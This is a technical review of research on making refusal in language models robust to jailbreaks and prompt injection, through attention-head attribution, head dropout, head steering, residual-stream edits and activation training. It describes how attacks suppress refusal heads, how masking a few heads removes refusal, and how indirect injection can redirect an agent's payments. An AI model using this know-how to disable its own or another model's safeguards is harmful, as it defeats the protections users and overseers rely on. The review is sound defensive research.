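Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, score each head by how much it writes along the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. With h for the head's output and r for the refusal direction,

score = |h · r| / |r|.

This score measures a direct effect on r. Because it takes the absolute value of h · r, a head that writes against refusal can score as highly as one that writes towards it. Huang and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each of 50 harmful requests and masked the highest-scoring ones. The rankings overlapped considerably, and in Llama-2 four heads came near the top for every request.

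The "few" heads in the title can number in the dozens. In the Llama-3 example, the model gave a detailed harmful answer with 50 of its 1,024 heads masked. With about 200 masked, replies became too short or incoherent to judge. In Qwen-7B, 46 percent of replies at that point began with an apology for not understanding the request, which a keyword test could easily mistake for a refusal.

Huang and colleagues compared the combined score of the top eight heads on plain requests and on versions produced by several automated attacks. The attacks lowered the score in every model, but they did not all weaken the same heads. In Llama-2, one attack almost eliminated the contribution of one important head while raising another's above its normal level. Strengthening the heads that one attack suppresses might therefore not protect a model against a different attack.

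A lower score doesn't prove that the attack succeeded by suppressing those heads. Yin, Han and Li (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They collected pairs of prompts in which Llama-2 or Llama-3 refused the plain request but answered the attacked version. About 10,000 attack prompts yielded only 378 such pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. Some heads that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests became much less active under attack. These were mostly in early layers, while others in the middle layers became more active.

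When Yin, Han and Li suppressed eight of the vulnerable early heads on requests that the model normally refuses, attack success rose from zero to over 95 percent. Losing these heads' refusal signal is therefore enough to make the model comply, although real attacks may also work in other ways. They traced the loss of this signal to the text that the attack adds around the request, which contributed negatively to it.

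Rescaling a head could backfire if the surrounding text reverses its refusal signal. If the request contributes 1 to the signal and the surrounding text contributes −1.5, the head's output is −0.5, and doubling it gives −1. It is unclear whether strengthening the middle-layer heads would produce refusal. They seem like better candidates because they stay active, but the models complied even when the signal from these heads was strong.

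Yin, Han and Li instead built a detector that reads the surviving signals directly. It performed competitively with existing detectors without any training. This avoids downstream compensation, since later layers can't cancel a signal the detector has already read.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

If attacks succeed by suppressing a small group of heads, one response is to train the model to refuse without depending on that group. Huang and colleagues did this by randomly switching off heads during safety training, a method they call attention head-level dropout. At each training step, they gave every head in every layer a 50 percent chance of being off and doubled the outputs of the remaining heads to keep the average total the same. All heads were on when the model was in use.

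A model that relies on one head to refuse would lose that head in half the training steps. If any one of eight heads were enough to refuse, all eight would be off in only one step out of 256. Training therefore rewards the model for having several ways to refuse.

The training data consisted of 256 harmful requests with the model's own replies, plus ordinary requests to preserve its other abilities. Dropout applied only to the harmful requests, and the training objective was

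0.2 × loss on harmful requests with dropout + 0.8 × loss on ordinary requests without it.

The table shows the percentage of harmful replies under four attacks, before and after training. A separate safety model judged the replies.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
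| Qwen | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen-2 | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

The models largely kept their other abilities. Across seven standard tests, no model's score fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. Refusal rates on harmless requests that sound dangerous changed by −2.4 to +2 points, so the models were not simply refusing everything.

These are large improvements, but the experiment doesn't show that dropout caused them. Huang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same data without dropout, and further training on 256 harmful requests might have produced much of the gain. The trained models could lose more top-ranked heads before answering harmful requests, which is consistent with refusal being spread over more heads but also with a stronger refusal signal. The researchers also kept the attacks' original settings, so the results are weaker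 evidence about an attacker who designs a new method around this defence.

Head dropout could also make models compensate more. During this training, a later head that promotes refusal only when an earlier one is missing would help the model as much as two heads that always promote refusal together. But the later head might not compensate if an attack makes the earlier head produce the wrong output rather than suppressing its output.

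*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to directions in the residual stream. The method finds a direction whose removal stops the model refusing, then trains the model to refuse with that direction removed. It repeats these steps with all the directions found so far removed, to produce multiple directions that can each trigger refusal independently. This builds redundancy more deliberately than random dropout, because each round removes whatever the model currently depends on to refuse.

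### Removing the heads that continue a harmful answer

Some attacks make the model appear to have already started complying, so that continuing is the natural next step. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B. They used path patching to shortlist ten heads, then zeroed each one during the attack. They called a head a safety head if zeroing it raised the attack success rate and a continuation head if zeroing it lowered the rate.

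They then zeroed one, two or three heads of each kind in Llama-2. The table shows attack success on three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Heads zeroed | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct (100) | Continuation | 58% | 46% | 45% | 44% |
| | Safety | 58% | 66% | 71% | 75% |
| | Random | 58% | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| JailbreakBench (100) | Continuation | 26% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
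| AdvBench (520) | Continuation | 16.0% | 14.8% | 13.5% | 11.2% |

On MaliciousInstruct, removing the first continuation head stopped twelve attacks, but removing the second and third stopped only one more each. Those later gains are too small to attribute to compensation with any confidence, since removing one or two random heads also changed the rate by two points. On the much larger AdvBench set, the gains grew with each removal, which stopped about 6, 7 and 12 more attacks in turn.

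If the levelling-off on MaliciousInstruct is real, it has several possible explanations:

- The second and third heads may simply matter less.
- The heads may work in sequence, so that removing the first already breaks the chain. Heads that can replace one another would tend to show the opposite pattern, with a small first effect and a larger joint one.
- The first removal may have flipped the borderline requests, leaving ones where the model is much further from refusing.
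- Other components may have compensated for the later removals.

Attack success rates can't distinguish these explanations, but measuring logits and freezing the other components could. The first head's effect may also be somewhat exaggerated, because Deng and colleagues classified the heads by their effects on the same three sets of requests.

Strengthening safety heads worked better than deleting continuation heads. On MaliciousInstruct, multiplying one safety head's output by five reduced attack success from 58 percent to 41 percent. Amplifying two heads by the same factor reduced it to 25 percent, and amplifying three reduced it to 16 percent. On JailbreakBench, however, adding the third head raised attack success from 14 to 16 percent. The gains from amplifying a single head levelled off beyond about four times its normal strength.

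Deng and colleagues therefore developed a method that compares whole runs of the model. At each token, they run it normally, once with the safety heads amplified and once with the continuation heads amplified. Then

new logits = normal logits + α × (safety-run logits − continuation-run logits).

Later layers respond normally in every run, so the difference between the logits already includes any compensation. If later layers cancel most of the amplification, a larger α can offset the cancellation without pushing the heads further from their normal range.

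This reduced attack success on MaliciousInstruct to 10 percent in Llama-2 and from 68 to 7 percent in Qwen. Using random heads in the same formula left attack success at 53 percent in Llama-2 and 67 percent in Qwen, so the choice of heads mattered. In Qwen, the method also lowered accuracy on an instruction-following test from 72.5 to 61.6 percent. Training a copy of the model to imitate the steered one restored almost all of that accuracy and kept attack success at 5 percent.

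Deng and colleagues chose α using the same two test sets they report these results on, which probably makes the method look a little better than it is. Ordinary safety fine-tuning also reduced attack success to about 10 percent in both models, though it harmed other abilities more than the imitation training did. All the results concern one form of attack, and replies stopped after 32 tokens, so any later change of course would not have counted.

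### Learning the edit from attacks

An engineer can include attack prompts when choosing which heads to edit. *ASGuard* finds heads that are active in successful attacks of a particular kind, then learns a fixed rescaling for them. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing the heads before learning the edit is a mistake, because the best heads to edit depend on how strong the edits can be.

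The method learns which heads to rescale and how to rescale them at the same time. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and multiplies each selected head's output by a positive factor. A small formula calculates this factor from the head's query, the vector that helps determine which tokens the head attends to, so the same head can be strengthened on one prompt and weakened on another. The rescaling applies only while the model reads the prompt. Training favours the heads and factors that make the desired reply most likely, so it already accounts for compensation on the training prompts.

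Obidov and colleagues trained on 120 prompts, half of them harmful, covering plain requests and two types of attack. They tested on 2,115 new harmful prompts covering nine types of attack, six of which were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts rejected.

| Model | No defence | ASGuard | AttentionSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 87.5 | 90.9 | 99.4 |
| DeepSeek | 61.7 | 62.7 | 98.5 |
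| OpenChat-3.5 | 43.2 | 97.6 | 97.4 |

With ASGuard, OpenChat answered only 71 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 97 percent under AttentionSwitch. But in Llama-3.1, AttentionSwitch nearly doubled the refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 7.6 to 14 percent.

This is the strongest evidence here that rescaling heads can work on unfamiliar attacks. But AttentionSwitch worked best when it edited 20 to 30 percent of the heads, or about 200 to 300 in a model with 1,024. The test also used a fixed set of prompts, which is easier to withstand than an attacker who keeps searching for weaknesses in the edited model.

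### Editing the source or the output

Attribution often favours components close to the output. An edit there may block one way of expressing information but leave that information available to other components. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* with facts such as which sport an athlete plays.

In the three models Guo and colleagues studied, certain MLP layers look up the fact and add it to the residual stream. Later heads and MLP layers extract it and turn it into an answer. To replace the true answer with a false one, Guo and colleagues retrained either the lookup layers or components that scored highly on measures of effect on the output, such as attribution patching. They kept the number of retrained weights about equal in both cases, then tried to recover the original facts.

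- **A different question format.** When they changed the sports of selected athletes and then asked multiple-choice questions, only edits to the lookup layers carried over well. Those models gave the new answer more than 40 percent more often than models edited in other ways.
- **Paraphrases.** On a broader set of facts, edits to the lookup layers also survived rewording best.
- **Relearning.** Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true answers for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the supposedly forgotten facts recovered to as much as 63 percent after output-based edits, but only to about 20 percent after lookup edits.
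- **Internal traces.** After output-based edits, probes could still read the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy. After lookup edits, they found much less of it.

The advantage didn't hold when the task was to change the answer for every athlete in a sport, where most methods did about equally well. The relearning test was informative only for the selected athletes, because the other tasks were either too easy or too hard to relearn whichever method was used.

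These edits changed MLP weights, so they are only indirect evidence about attention heads. But they show how an edit can fail even when later components don't compensate for it. The original fact remains in the residual stream, and components the edit did not change can use it when the question format changes. An engineer who deletes the heads that write a harmful answer could have the same problem.

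Removing a fact's source helps to delete it, but that doesn't mean engineers should strengthen refusal as early in the model as possible. Refusal needs a source that still responds when an attacker disguises the request, and the early heads that Yin, Han and Li studied were the ones that stopped responding.

### Defences that are not confined to heads

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) edits the residual stream to defend against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in web pages or emails that an AI agent reads. The method finds a direction by comparing cases where a model follows such instructions with cases where it resists them. At a few layers, it subtracts that direction from the vector of every token of retrieved text, then rescales each vector to its original length. Because the edit is always on, attackers can't avoid it by fooling a detector.

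On a standard set of agent tasks, CounterSteer reduced the rate of successful attacks from 10–49 percent to 0.6–8 percent across five models. The models kept at least 93 percent of their usefulness on ordinary tasks. An adaptive attacker, which rewrites its instructions after seeing the defended agent's response, succeeded 17.5 and 18.8 percent of the time against the two most thoroughly tested models, compared with 67 and 73 percent without the defence. Even when Russinovich gave the attacker the exact vector and access to gradients, it succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases.

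CounterSteer's main weakness was attacks that leave the agent's planned action alone but change a detail, such as the recipient of a payment. Russinovich tried 24 wordings on each of 18 cases. CounterSteer reduced the success rate per attempt from 71 to 30 percent, but at least one wording still worked in 13 cases, compared with all 18 without the defence. It therefore gave much less protection against an attacker who could keep trying than against a single attempt.

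Compensation is probably not the main reason for this weakness. Russinovich could detect the model's decision to use the attacker's detail in its activations only while the model was writing that detail, well after the retrieved text that CounterSteer edits. Steering the model while it wrote did not remove the decision either. The defence also depends on the size of the edit relative to the rest of the residual stream. In one test, artificially lengthening the relevant vectors by 25 percent was enough to make attacks succeed again, although the attack text Russinovich tried could lengthen them by only about 1 percent.

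SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the whole model, did much better on the same wordings, failing in only 1 of 18 cases. But *Heads of Security* (2026), which trains individual heads to ignore injected instructions, cites a stronger attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that succeeded almost every time against a larger model protected by SecAlign.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, train the model to treat a disguised request like the plain one. They record the original model's activations on the plain request, at the few tokens just before its reply begins. They then train the model to produce the same activations on the disguised version, with

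loss = sum over layers and tokens of |activation on disguised request − original activation on plain request|².

The loss covers every layer's output, so it penalises any difference that remains after the later layers respond. Compensation that undid the correction on a training prompt would therefore increase the loss. A fixed edit to a few heads has no such feedback.

Shah and colleagues compared activation training with training the model to reproduce the right reply, using the same pairs of prompts. Trained attackers succeeded almost every time against all five undefended reasoning models. On harmful requests, activation training reduced their success to nearly zero in three models, and it was generally more reliable than training on replies. It also kept models refusing when the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with a chain of thought that favoured compliance.

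Defenses that did better on fixed tests sometimes did worse against trained attackers. On one fixed benchmark for prompt injection in GPT-OSS-20B, 4.4 percent of attacks succeeded after training on replies, compared with 29.6 percent after activation training. Against a trained attacker, the rates were 57.4 and 37.0 percent, respectively. Neither method protected Gemma-4 well against trained prompt-injection attacks. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers with access to gradients.

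The training appears to work largely by shifting activations in one direction. In Qwen3-8B, adding that direction to the original model made it refuse attacks, and subtracting it from the trained model made it comply. At the highest strength, adding it also made the original model refuse about 21 percent of harmless prompts. A fixed vector may therefore provide some of the same protection but be worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

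### Side effects of steering for other purposes

Later edits unrelated to safety can still weaken a safety fix. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three chat models for ordinary purposes, using vectors computed from harmless prompts. One vector made the models more likely to answer, and the other made them use JSON.

Both steering vectors worked as intended, and both made the models less safe. With the compliance vector, Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests rose from 2 to 38.5 percent. With the JSON vector, Llama-2's rose from 0 to 11.5 percent. Steering also raised the success rate of one automated attack against Llama-2, from 77 percent to 89 percent with the JSON vector and 95 percent with the compliance vector. Two other attacks also became more successful, but those tests used only 50 requests each.

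Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering reduces the model's safety margin. If the model detects harm from the dot product of its activation h and a direction w, adding a steering vector αv changes this signal by α(w · v). Suppose a request's signal is 1 unit above the refusal threshold, and steering lowers it by 0.6. The model still refuses the plain request, but an attacker now has to lower the signal by only 0.4 instead of 1.

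In support of this, the steered models' predictions changed most in the first few tokens of a reply, where chat models usually start to refuse or comply. Xiong and colleagues also report that about 60 percent of steered harmful requests crossed into the harmless region of a two-dimensional map of the model's activations, but this is weaker evidence because the mapping method distorts distances. Including harmful prompts in the data for the steering vector reduced the damage in early tests.

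The experiments steered the residual stream directly, but steering heads could have the same side effect. An engineer who steers a few heads to improve formatting could weaken refusal, even if none of those heads scored highly for refusal.

### When a head-level fix is likely to last

For an edit meant to strengthen refusal, let R be the unedited model's refusal signal on a prompt, D the edit's direct change to that signal and C the compensation. If the model refuses at a level T, the fix holds only when

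R + D + C ≥ T

for every harmful prompt the attacker can write, not just on average.

If the engineer rescales a head, D is proportional to what the head contributes on that prompt. The fix therefore works under attack only if the edited heads stay active and their contributions keep the right sign. Adding a fixed vector avoids this dependence but also pushes harmless requests towards refusal. A scaling factor that adjusts to the prompt, as in AttentionSwitch, is a reasonable compromise if it still adjusts correctly on unfamiliar attacks.

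Attackers can also lower R through components that the engineer didn't edit. Editing more heads or token positions leaves them fewer ways to do this, and a larger margin above T lets R fall further before it reaches T. This favours broad edits over ones limited to the few highest-scoring heads.

C matters most when it varies between prompts, because no single edit strength can then correct for it. If later layers cancel almost all of the edit on some attacks, a stronger edit may do little against them and cause needless refusals on other prompts. Engineers should therefore measure C on successful attacks as well as on the requests used to choose the heads.

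Deletion must meet a stricter condition. The unwanted behaviour has to stay below its threshold on every prompt, and a single working route through the model can bring it back. An edit is more likely to last if it removes the information that all the routes depend on. If several components can supply that information independently, the engineer has to remove it from all of them.

The test should include an attacker who can search for weaknesses in the edited model, with as many attempts as a real attacker would have. Engineers should also repeat the test whenever they add another steering vector or retrain the model, since either change can alter R and C even if the edited heads stay the same.
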